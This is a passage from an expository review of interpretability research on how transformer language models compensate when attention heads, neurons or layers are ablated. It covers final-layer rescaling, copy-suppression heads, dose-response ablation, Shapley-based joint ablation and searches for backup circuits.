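McGrath and colleagues had ablated whole layers on prompts about facts. Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also follows the loss of a single head on ordinary text. They used GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models and up to a million tokens from the Pile, the collection of text used to train Pythia. They replaced the output of each head, one at a time, with its output on unrelated text. A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

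Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, in models of every family and size they tested. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's score by a small but noticeable amount. They rejected any general rule, such as "late heads recover 70 per cent", because the amount varied widely between heads and, for the same head, between tokens.

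For some tokens, the compensation was larger than the loss, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. In Pythia-410M, one head had large direct effects on some tokens, but the size of the effect on a token was a poor predictor of how much ablating the head would hurt the prediction. An experimenter who tested that head on a few sentences could find it important, unimportant or even harmful, depending on the sentences.

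Rushing and Nanda had the impression, from evidence they describe as anecdotal, that the rest of the model does not compensate at all when some kinds of attention head are ablated. Their examples were previous-token heads, which pass on information about the preceding token, and induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

They also observed that the backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text without any ablation. These heads are therefore backups only in sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the name movers normally move the name.

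Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out under ablation even when later components partly compensate for their loss. If one head has a direct effect of 2.0 and another 0.1, repairing 40 per cent of the first head's effect still leaves a loss of 1.2, twelve times the second head's whole effect. But researchers may misclassify heads of middling importance, and they may overlook a head if later components restore everything it contributed.

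### Larger models and other architectures

Gupta and colleagues compared self-repair in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six had learned from the same text in the same order, which makes differences in size easier to isolate. The task was again indirect object identification. Removing ten heads does more damage in some models than in others, so the researchers estimated what would happen in each model if the ablated heads' lost direct effect were exactly 0.5:

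| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Self-repair | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |

The smallest model more than made up for the loss, while the largest recovered about a quarter of it. Gupta and colleagues also saw repair decline with model size in OPT, another family of models.

Model size can't be the only influence on compensation, because McGrath and colleagues found that later components restored about 70 per cent of the loss in a model with 7 billion parameters. They used factual prompts, ablated whole layers, chose a different replacement value and studied a differently trained model, and any of these differences could explain the higher figure.

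Compensation also follows milder damage than ablation. Engineers often store a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. When Gupta and colleagues did this to ten heads in Pythia-410M, using a deliberately poor rounding method, the heads' direct effect on the logit difference fell by 1.70, but the logit difference itself fell by only 0.54. The other components and the rescaling made up for about two thirds of the loss.

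*Every Ablation Is a Dose* extends the evidence to Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, the researchers weakened or reversed the signal from one or two neurons responsible for about half of the answer, and measured how later units responded. Of the 81 units measured across the four models, 52 offset the loss, 16 added to it, and 13 showed no reliable response. The researchers chose units whose outputs were connected with words for truth or falsity, so these numbers don't show how common compensation is among units in general.

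Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family by ablating induction heads. They looked for heads that became more important after the ablation and added them to a circuit for continuing repeated sequences. In all eight models, the enlarged circuit matched the whole model's response to the ablation better than one enlarged with random heads. This suggests that other heads can compensate for missing induction heads, contrary to Rushing and Nanda's impression. But in three models, adding the next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well, so the result may partly reflect several heads already doing the same job before the ablation.

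Similar compensation occurs in MambaVision, an image-processing network that combines attention with Mamba layers, which handle their input as a sequence. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block with an equally large disturbance unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

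### Recovering from damaged text

Language models can also give the right answer when part of the prompt is missing or misspelt. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, distinguish this from compensation after an ablation. Their experiments damage the prompt but leave the model intact, and the model can often use the remaining text. For example, with the 6 deleted from "2, 4, 6, 8, 10", the other numbers still show the pattern.

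Garg and Beck trained two small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences. Neither model saw a damaged sequence during training, yet both could often continue one correctly. Garg and Beck also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, general knowledge and reading comprehension questions. They deleted words, replaced them, scrambled their letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, but kept the information needed to identify the correct answer. These models may have learned some of the answers during training, so a correct answer alone does not show that a model recovered what was missing.

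Garg and Beck traced the recovery by running a model on the damaged text, restoring the original internal values at some positions, and measuring how much the correct token's score changed. The larger of their two small models had ten layers. At its start, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an undamaged one. A few layers later, restoring undamaged positions had more effect, and by the end almost all the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. The large language models showed the same progression, though at different depths.

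In one experiment, Garg and Beck ablated up to all eight heads in a single layer of the ten-layer model while it processed damaged text, and accuracy hardly changed on average. They concluded that recovery from damaged text does not depend on the heads of any one layer. But later layers might also have compensated for the missing heads, so accuracy alone cannot separate the two kinds of recovery.

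## What causes the compensation in language models

Rushing and Nanda found that some of the compensation for a missing head comes from a step that researchers often treat as a technicality, in which the model divides the final vector by that vector's size. They had expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of the compensation.

### The final rescaling

An ablation that shortens the final vector also shrinks the divisor, so every remaining contribution counts for more. Let S be the divisor in the intact model and S′ the divisor after an ablation that removes a head's whole direct effect. If no later component responds:

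new logit difference = (old logit difference − head's direct effect) × S / S′

Suppose the logit difference is 10, the head supplies 1 of it, and S / S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head would reduce the difference to 9 without the rescaling, but the rescaling brings it to 9 × 1.02 = 9.18. A 2 per cent change in the divisor therefore restores 18 per cent of the head's direct effect. The restored share is so large because the rescaling multiplies the whole remaining 9, while the head supplied only 1.

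Removing a head shortens the vector most if the head's output points in the same direction as the combined output of the other components. If the other components add up to a vector of length 10 and the head adds 0.2 in the same direction, removing the head cuts the length from 10.2 to 10, or about 2 per cent. If the head's output is at right angles to the rest, removing it cuts the length by only 0.02 per cent. Rushing and Nanda suggest that outputs often line up on tokens where a head strongly supports the right answer, because other components are probably supporting it too.

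They checked this with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91 per cent of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99 per cent when they used its mean output, and all of them when they used zeros. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though that head's output had also been raising it. Later heads or MLP layers could not have caused this increase, because the model has none after that layer.

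Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and several models, and they treat the figure as a rough indication. On many tokens the rescaling restored more than the head had contributed, but they cap each token at 100 per cent, so the average leaves out the excess. An average of 30 per cent could come from restoring 30 per cent on every token, or from restoring everything on three tokens in ten and nothing on the others. They also sometimes describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

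This kind of compensation can occur even if no other component can do the missing head's work. Researchers can exclude it by keeping the divisor at its original value during the ablation.

### Components that work against a prediction

In GPT-2 small's name task, two negative name movers lower the score of the name that the name movers raise. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary text. They found a general mechanism with three steps:

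1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers the token's score, which makes the correct continuation, "war", more probable.

An ablation that kept only this mechanism preserved 77 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The weights support the same description, since for 85 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. Unlike the resistor in Gregory's radio, this head is a suppressor, and the evidence comes from its weights and normal behaviour rather than from the symptoms of removing it.

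A suppressor can compensate for an ablation by subtracting less, without adding anything. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds some amount to a score and a later one that subtracts 0.7 times that amount. If the early component adds 1, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the early component also stops the later one from subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3 rather than 1. The self-repair formula then gives 0.7, although no component has started adding to the score.

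McDougall and colleagues tested whether the negative heads depend on the name movers in this way by replacing what the two heads received from them with the name movers' output on sentences about other names. In the sentence about Mary and John, the negative heads normally attend more to "Mary", but after the change they attended almost equally to both names. The researchers also ablated the name movers and added up the changes in every later head's contribution. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the repair.

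The negative heads can also compensate for each other. Once head 7 has lowered a token's score, the second negative head, in layer 11, has less to suppress. If researchers ablate head 7, the second head suppresses the token more.

McDougall and colleagues tentatively suggest that training produces such heads because they correct crude copying by earlier components or prevent overconfident predictions. Removing head 7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. Copy suppression also occurs, more weakly, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

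Single neurons can also oppose a prediction. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers lowered the preferred token's score less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced this effect to erasure neurons, which partly cancel what an earlier component has added. In Pythia-160M, they ablated an attention head just before the last MLP layer and identified, for each token, the neuron that compensated the most. On most tokens, that neuron lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, even though the layer as a whole usually raised the score.

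A few neurons can account for a large part of the compensation. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but on more than 40 per cent of the tokens tested, the strongest single neuron restored at least 10 per cent of an ablated head's direct effect. The strongest neurons vary with the text, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

Such figures can exaggerate the effect of the strongest neurons. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40 per cent of the neurons in the layer also change slightly, and that many of those changes cancel out. If, for example, the strongest neurons add 0.8 and the rest subtract 0.5, the layer restores only 0.3.

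### Backup heads that change what they attend to

According to McDougall and colleagues, backup name movers respond to the name movers in the opposite way from negative heads:

| Type of head | When the name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After losing the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to "Mary" more | lowers its score | lowers it less |
| Backup | attends to "Mary" less | raises its score | raises it more |

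Both changes favour "Mary" after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues calculated the first column of effects from the weights. For each of 141 names, they calculated how a name mover's output would change a later head's attention to all 141. The output increased the negative heads' attention to the name it contained and reduced the backup heads' attention to that name.

It is unclear which part of the name movers' output controls the backups. McDougall and colleagues took the signal that sets the backups' attention and removed the part of the name movers' output that raises Mary's score. Most of the backups' contributions hardly changed, so some other part must matter, but the researchers could not say what it represents.

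Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backups may respond to a signal showing whether an earlier head has already supplied the name. On this account, which they call speculative, an early component marks that the sentence needs a name. The first head able to supply the name does so and cancels the mark, and a later head supplies it only if the mark is still there. Consistent with this, they found that the backups copied the name when given the input that the name movers normally receive. They also found that some heads contributed less when the head's own output was added to its input, as a cancelled mark would predict. But other heads contributed more in the same test, so the account can't be true of heads in general.

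### Ablation as a dose

These studies compared an intact model with an ablated one and looked for components whose contributions had changed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* points out that two states cannot show whether a component switched on after the loss or had been responding to the ablated component all along. The researchers therefore changed the ablated component's signal by degrees.

In the task of judging whether statements were true, each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The paper calls the one or two neurons responsible for about half of a model's verdict the core. Suppose a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two values, and let Δ be a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then delivers a dose of

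λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its own value and −1 if it takes its partner's value. At the midpoint between these values, the dose is 0 and the neuron has the same value for both statements.

Every ordinary ablation also delivers a dose, but the data determine its size. Zeroing has very different effects on these three pairs:

| Activation on the statement | Activation on its partner | m | Δ | Dose from zeroing |
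|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | −4 | −4 |

For the first pair, zeroing only removes the neuron's signal about truth. For the second, it completely reverses the signal, and for the third, it goes far beyond a reversal.

Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the prompts are balanced, but individual pairs can receive large doses. If the mean is 5 and a pair has activations of 6.2 and 5.8, the dose is 2 × (6 − 5) / (−0.4) = −5. The largest dose the researchers found from mean ablation had a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from the same task gives a dose of about 1 if the other statement has the same answer and about −1 if it has the opposite one, and the two are equally likely.

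To measure a later unit's contribution at a given dose, the researchers replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, under the same treatment of the core. They recorded how far the correct verdict's lead over the wrong one fell. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution E came close to a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes from information that does not pass through the core, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. When the core's signal weakens, a unit with a positive γ (a relay) supports the verdict less, and a unit with a negative γ (a counterweight) supports it more.

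Take a counterweight with an own of 0.2 and a γ of −0.5. In the intact model it contributes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so it works against the verdict. At a dose of −1 it contributes 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. A researcher who saw only these two values might conclude that a backup had switched on. Intermediate doses distinguish the counterweight from a unit that really does switch on:

| Dose | Counterweight | Unit that switches on |
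|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Changing the contribution from −0.3 to 0.7 requires swapping the core's values between the two statements, which zeroing cannot do. If the activations are 4 and 0, zeroing gives a dose of −1 on the first statement and 1 on the second, where the activation was already 0. The average dose is 0, so the average contribution is 0.2. The two doses cancel for any constant value, so a constant can remove the core's −0.5 but cannot turn it into +0.5.

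### How well the line fits

Of the 68 later units with reliable slopes, 52 offset the loss (counterweights) and 16 added to it (relays). The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then took new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model.

One counterweight in Gemma, a neuron that promotes the word "wrong", reduced the correct verdict's lead on true statements by 1.42 in the intact model. After a full swap, it increased the lead by 0.47. The strongest counterweight in Qwen reduced the lead by 2.86 before the swap and by 0.50 after it, so it compensated by reducing the lead less. The models responded similarly before instruction tuning, which suggests that the counterweights arise in the original training.

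Researchers can partly predict the size of the response from the weights alone. The more closely the core's output matched what a later unit reads from the stream, the steeper the unit's line tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation. However, the match predicted how much each unit contributes in the intact model about as well, so it is not specific evidence for the slope. It also doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

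For a prominent counterweight in each of three models, rescaling by normalization could account for at most 4.5 per cent of the change here. It also could not have turned opposition into support, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. This result is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because a swap replaces one active value with another and need not shorten the final vector, and the paper does not extend the 4.5 per cent figure to deletions.

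In GPT-2 small's name task, the researchers swapped the values of two name movers in layer 9. Of the ten later heads in the known circuit, seven fit the law, all as counterweights. One of these, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Five of the other six were backup name movers. Across the ten heads, the slopes were related to the weights that determine what a head attends to, but not to those that determine what it copies. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers influence what the later heads attend to.

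The second negative name mover had a curved response. It receives much of the name movers' signal through the copy-suppression head, which was also responding to the swap. When the researchers also fixed the copy-suppression head at its swapped value, the response became nearly straight.

The results for the name task are somewhat fragile. Without the measurements from the intact model, two of the later heads no longer had reliable slopes. A head in an earlier layer, which the swap cannot affect, appeared to have one.

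In the four larger models, the evidence is stronger for a smooth response than for an exactly straight line. The new doses lay between the fitted ones, and interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the results better than the fitted line did. The responses level off beyond a full swap.

The evidence also comes mainly from one task and one position in the text, where the model outputs its answer. The paper suggests that uncontrolled doses explain variation that earlier researchers attributed to noise, but it does not replicate Rushing and Nanda's experiment. It is not obvious how to define the dose on ordinary text, because most tokens have no counterpart with the opposite answer.

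### Standing opposition or dormant backups

Whether a component was already opposing the missing head affects what the ablation reveals about that head. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.3. Two different arrangements would give this result:

| | Other component, intact model | Other component, after ablation | Total, intact model | Total, after ablation |
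|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing opposition | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

If the opponent was already active before the ablation, it and the head together added only 0.3 to the intact model's score, and the ablation measured that net amount correctly. But if a backup became active only when the head was removed, the head had been adding the whole 1, and the ablation hid most of that contribution.

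A unit that contributes almost nothing in the intact model may still be a counterweight. For one neuron in Mistral, the fitted line has an own term of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093. These nearly cancel in the intact model, where the neuron contributes 0.002, but a full swap raises its contribution to 0.188. Someone who compared only those two states would probably call this neuron a dormant backup, although its contribution starts to rise as soon as the core's signal weakens.

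To tell a counterweight from a dormant backup, researchers need to measure how the suspected backup responds to small changes in the main component. They could weaken the main component by a tenth, then by a quarter, and see whether the suspected backup responds in proportion or does nothing until the loss is larger. They could also strengthen the main component slightly, keeping it within its normal range. A counterweight should then oppose it more, while a dormant backup should not change. Observing that the two components vary together on ordinary text would be weaker evidence, because an earlier component could be driving both.

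There is good evidence of standing opposition from the copy-suppression head and erasure neurons, which researchers can observe lowering scores in intact models. The evidence is less clear for the backup name movers. The contribution of head 6 in layer 10 tripled in Gong and colleagues' ablation, but the head's slope in the dose experiment was only −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero.

Head 6 may respond only to a more severe loss, which would make it a dormant backup and count against the paper's explanation. But the two experiments also differed in method, since Gong and colleagues zeroed three name movers and the dose experiment swapped two. With a different comparison value, all ten later heads, including head 6, had reliable slopes. Weakening all three name movers in small steps would show whether head 6 responds from the start.

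## Ablating components jointly to expose redundancy

Ablating an attention head and its backup one at a time may cause little damage, leading a researcher to dismiss both. Ablating them in the same run shows that the model needed at least one of them. Similarly, damaging the colliculus and another structure in the same monkey revealed a role for the colliculus that was not apparent from damaging it alone.

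### Two parts

Suppose a system scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, and has two parts, A and B. The interaction between the parts is the loss from ablating both, minus the losses from ablating each alone:

interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

| | Lose A | Lose B | Lose both | Interaction | Shapley value of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
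| The system needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Each part does half the work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A part's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over every order in which the parts can be added. Suppose a system has two parts and scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If either part is enough, the first one added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. If the system needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each part comes first in half of the orders, so its value is 0.5 in both cases. Ranking parts by Shapley value therefore can't distinguish a system that still works after losing either part from one that needs both.

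The interaction can also be written as a difference:

interaction = loss of A when B is missing − loss of A when B is present

The Shapley value of A is the average of the same two losses. They are 1 and 0 if either part is enough, and 0 and 1 if the system needs both. The average is 1/2 either way, so it doesn't show whether the parts are redundant.

A positive interaction does not prove that one part is a spare for the other. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had killed pairs of sensory neurons in a small worm and tested how well it moved towards various chemicals. The ASE pair mattered most. Another pair, ASH, helps the worm avoid toxic substances, and on average the worm did better without it. For three of the four chemicals, losing ASE did more harm if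 ASH was also missing. This is a positive interaction by the formula above, although ASH works against ASE and cannot replace it. Kaufman and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so they call the interaction negative. Single ablations help distinguish the two cases, because removing a spare changes nothing, while removing a part that works against the other tends to improve the score.

### More parts than anyone can test

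If any one of three parts is enough to perform a function, ablating one or two of them has no effect, but ablating all three eliminates the function. The interaction between any two parts is 0, so an experimenter who tested each part alone and every pair, but not all three together, would conclude that none of them matters.

A system of n parts has 2ⁿ combinations of intact and ablated parts. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and a researcher could test all of these. Testing all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ combinations would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years at a billion tests a second.

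One solution is to test some combinations and predict the results of the rest. For the worm's eight pairs of neurons, Kaufman and colleagues had results for 31 of the 256 combinations and estimated the others with a statistical model. When they predicted each of the known results from the others, the predictions explained 65 to 80 per cent of the variance, depending on the chemical.

They also analysed five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light, using 21 of the 32 possible knockouts. They condensed the results into a formula, in which a gene counts as 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is missing:

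survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

The fifth gene is omitted because it contributed too little. With every gene intact, survival is 1, and without RAD18 it is 0. Losing REV3 reduces survival by 0.61, losing RAD24 reduces it by 0.47, and losing both reduces it by 0.88. The joint loss is 0.20 less than the sum of the separate losses, so the interaction is −0.20. Part of the two genes' effect on survival depends on both being present, which a list of five Shapley values would not show.

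Multi-lesion Shapley analysis usually relies on random sampling instead:

1. Put the parts in a random order.
2. Ablate them one after another in that order, without restoring any.
3. At each step, credit the fall in performance to the part just ablated.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each part's credits.

Each order requires one more measurement than there are parts. In *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021), 100 orders of an image's 256 features require 25,700 runs of the model. In *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, a study of simulated brain networks, 1,000 orders gave practically the same values as 10,000.

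This method detects redundant parts that single ablations miss, because many of the orders remove the spare before the part. It can also detect parts that matter for other reasons. In the network that Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved to play Space Invaders, neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, although silencing it alone did no harm. But a redundant part's value shrinks as the number of spares grows. If any one of ten parts is enough, each gets 0.1, the same as a part that does a tenth of the work and has no spare.

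Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight "experts", sub-networks from which a router chooses for each token. The researchers ranked all 256 experts by their contribution to arithmetic, then tested the model on school mathematics problems with some of them removed. The intact model's accuracy was about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced it by only 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

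Dixit and colleagues suggest that the low-ranked experts may be redundant. Their figures don't establish this, because 70 experts that each did very little would give the same result. If the experts were redundant, removing them together should do more damage than the sum of removing each one alone. Removing the lowest five caused an average loss of 4 per cent, and removing all 70 caused a loss only three and a half times as large.

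### Ablate the main component, then measure again

Conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, avoids sampling by asking a narrower question. The researcher chooses a primary set of components, such as the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and looks for other components that matter more once the primary set is gone:

1. Run the intact model and record its scores for every token in the vocabulary.
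2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure the size of its effect on those scores.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new scores.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and measure the size of its effect on the new scores.
5. Subtract the effect in step 2 from the effect in step 4, and rank the candidates by this growth.

The effect size is the variance of the changes in token scores, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. If an ablation raises every score by the same amount, the model's predictions stay the same and the variance is 0. To compute this, the researcher doesn't need to know which token is correct. With 141 candidates, the procedure takes 284 measurements. With a small set of prompts, it takes about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

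Like the second formula for the interaction, step 5 compares the effect of ablating a part with and without another part present. If the primary set has several members, the comparison combines all the interactions between them and the candidate. For example, if three parts are interchangeable, ablating two of them as the primary set raises the effect of ablating the third from 0 to 1, even though all the pairwise interactions are 0. Interactions with opposite signs can still cancel out.

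Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements on the intact model may be unable to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Let p be 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it is not. Let b be the activity of a backup and c the activity of an irrelevant component, both equal to 1 until someone ablates them. Suppose that:

output = p + (1 − p) × b

| | Nothing else ablated | Backup ablated | Irrelevant component ablated |
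|---|---|---|---|
| Primary present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 |

While the primary component is present, the backup and the irrelevant component have the same activity, and ablating either one does not change the output. Small changes to either also have no effect, because the formula multiplies b by 0. Any score based on a component's own activity, its gradient (how strongly the output responds to small changes in it) or the effect of ablating it alone is therefore the same for both, but the two differ in the second row.

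The proof shows that such a model can exist, but real backups need not be perfectly dormant. The proof also covers only measurements of one component at a time. Comparing components can reveal a backup without any ablation. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers, and this ranking was almost as good as the one from conditional co-ablation.

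### How well it finds known backups

Eight of the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small are known backup name movers. Gong and colleagues scored each ranking of the heads by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Growth after ablating the name movers | 0.941 |
| Effect after ablating the name movers, without subtracting the earlier effect | 0.758 |
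| Best of four estimates of each head's own effect in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Growth after ablating matched wrong heads | about 0.40 |

To choose the wrong heads, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 most like the name movers in their depth in the model, the damage done by ablating them and the resulting change in the output. Ablating these sets did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are ablated and not just on how much damage the ablation does. The final rescaling doesn't explain the result either, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when the researchers held normalization at its original values.

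Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups. The comparison also favours the method, because the original researchers had found the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore listed five likely backups using only the intact model, mainly from what each head attends to and copies. For this second list, the AUC was 0.983 using growth and 0.444 using single ablations. Three of the five heads were also on the original list.

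Joint ablation confirms that the two groups of heads overlap in function. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and ablating all eleven lowered it by 1.30. The interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, so most of the damage appears only when both groups are ablated. Even then, about half of the original logit difference of 2.57 remained, so other components must also contribute to the answer.

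Gong and colleagues then tested whether the heads they had found could complete a circuit. They measured incompleteness as the gap between how the circuit and the whole model responded to ablating the name movers. A circuit without backups had a gap of 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the most growth reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. But adding the top eight heads from the ranking without subtraction reduced it to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. A circuit can therefore respond correctly to an ablation without containing the heads that respond in the model.

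The evidence from other models is weaker. In the eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the researchers ablated ten more heads along with the four strongest induction heads. When they chose the ten by growth, the damage to copying was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when they chose them at random. But choosing them by a gradient-based score from the intact models worked about as well. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.9 times as large as with random heads when they used this score, and 6.7 times as large when they used growth.

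Growth in a head's effect is also a poor guide to how much the head compensates. In twelve tests covering four kinds of attention head, the average rank correlation between the two was only 0.12. This may be partly because a head that opposes the answer can compensate by opposing it less. Its effect then shrinks, so ranking heads by growth puts it at the bottom.

The method also requires the researcher to know what to ablate first. If either of two heads can fully replace the other, ablating them one at a time reveals neither, so the researcher needs other evidence to identify one of them. For the name movers, that evidence was their large direct effect on the output.

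### Five induction heads and their community

Another way to choose components for joint ablation is to group them by their connections. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculated from the weights how closely each head's output matches what each later head reads from the residual stream. Wang then used a standard clustering method to sort GPT-2 small's heads into communities with many strong connections. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's strongest induction heads.

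To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again, and calculated how much better it predicted the second block than the first. He then replaced heads' outputs with their averages. The table shows the percentage of this advantage that each ablation destroyed. The last column is for equally many random heads from outside the community:

| Model | Five induction heads | Rest of the community | Whole community | Random heads |
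|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 61 | 73 | 95 | 2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 5 | 75 | 93 | 2 |
| GPT-2 large | 4 | 102 | 109 | 24 |
| Pythia-160M | 60 | 92 | 86 | 7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41 | 97 | 97 | 3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 64 | 101 | 101 | 64 |

(A figure above 100 means that the model predicted the second block worse than the first.)

GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large were the only models in which ablating the five induction heads barely reduced the advantage. In GPT-2 large, ablating the rest of the community eliminated copying, but that community contains a quarter of the model's heads, and ablating all of it also badly damaged predictions on ordinary text. GPT-2 medium provides cleaner evidence, because its community has only 47 of 384 heads and ablating random heads had little effect. The GPT-Neo result is weak evidence, since ablating random heads also destroyed most of the copying.

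Even in GPT-2 medium, the figure of 5 per cent understates the importance of the five heads. Wang's average losses imply that the intact model typically gave the correct token in the second block a probability of about 82 per cent. This fell to about 54 per cent without the five heads, and to less than 0.01 per cent without the rest of the community. The advantage is measured on a logarithmic scale, on which the first drop is much smaller than the second.

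Wang concludes that the other members of the community contain redundant mechanisms that single-head tests miss. The interactions in GPT-2 small support this for some of them. Ablating the community's previous-token head alone destroyed 1.9 per cent of the advantage, ablating the 24 other non-induction heads destroyed 13.5 per cent, and ablating all 25 destroyed 72.9 per cent. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the two separate effects by 57.5 percentage points, so the previous-token head and some of the others can largely make up for each other.

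Between the five induction heads and those 25 heads, however, the interaction is 94.7 − 60.8 − 72.9 = −39.0. Much of this is unavoidable, because the separate losses add up to 134 per cent and little more than 100 per cent could be lost. The negative interaction also fits what researchers know about copying. An induction head can find the token to copy only if earlier heads have marked each position with the token that came before it. Several heads may be able to supply these marks. They would then be redundant with each other, but the induction heads would still need at least one of them.

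If so, the results for GPT-2 medium do not show that the rest of the community, rather than the five induction heads, does the copying. The rest may include other induction heads, heads that supply the marks, or both. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by ablating the rest of the community while giving the five heads their normal input. If copying returned, that would show that the five heads can copy and that the others had been supplying their input.

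### The search for a second animacy circuit

A search for backup components can also find none. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models, with up to 4 billion parameters, predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. A person such as an engineer is likely after "The bridge was inspected by the", while a thing such as a storm is likely after "The bridge was flooded by the".

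For each model, the researchers ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on this choice. They took the smallest circuit that restored at least 85 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. Ablating only the 20 top-ranked connections left at most 6 per cent of the difference in any model. Ablating other sets of 20 from among the top 200 always left at least 58 per cent.

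To look for a backup, Punzo and colleagues removed the whole circuit and repeated the search among the remaining connections. The best new circuit restored at most 0.04 per cent of the difference. When they removed only the top 20 connections, the best new circuits restored between 1.6 and 5.6 per cent. These amounts are almost exactly what all the remaining connections together had preserved in the earlier ablation, so the search probably didn't miss a small backup that was working under these conditions.

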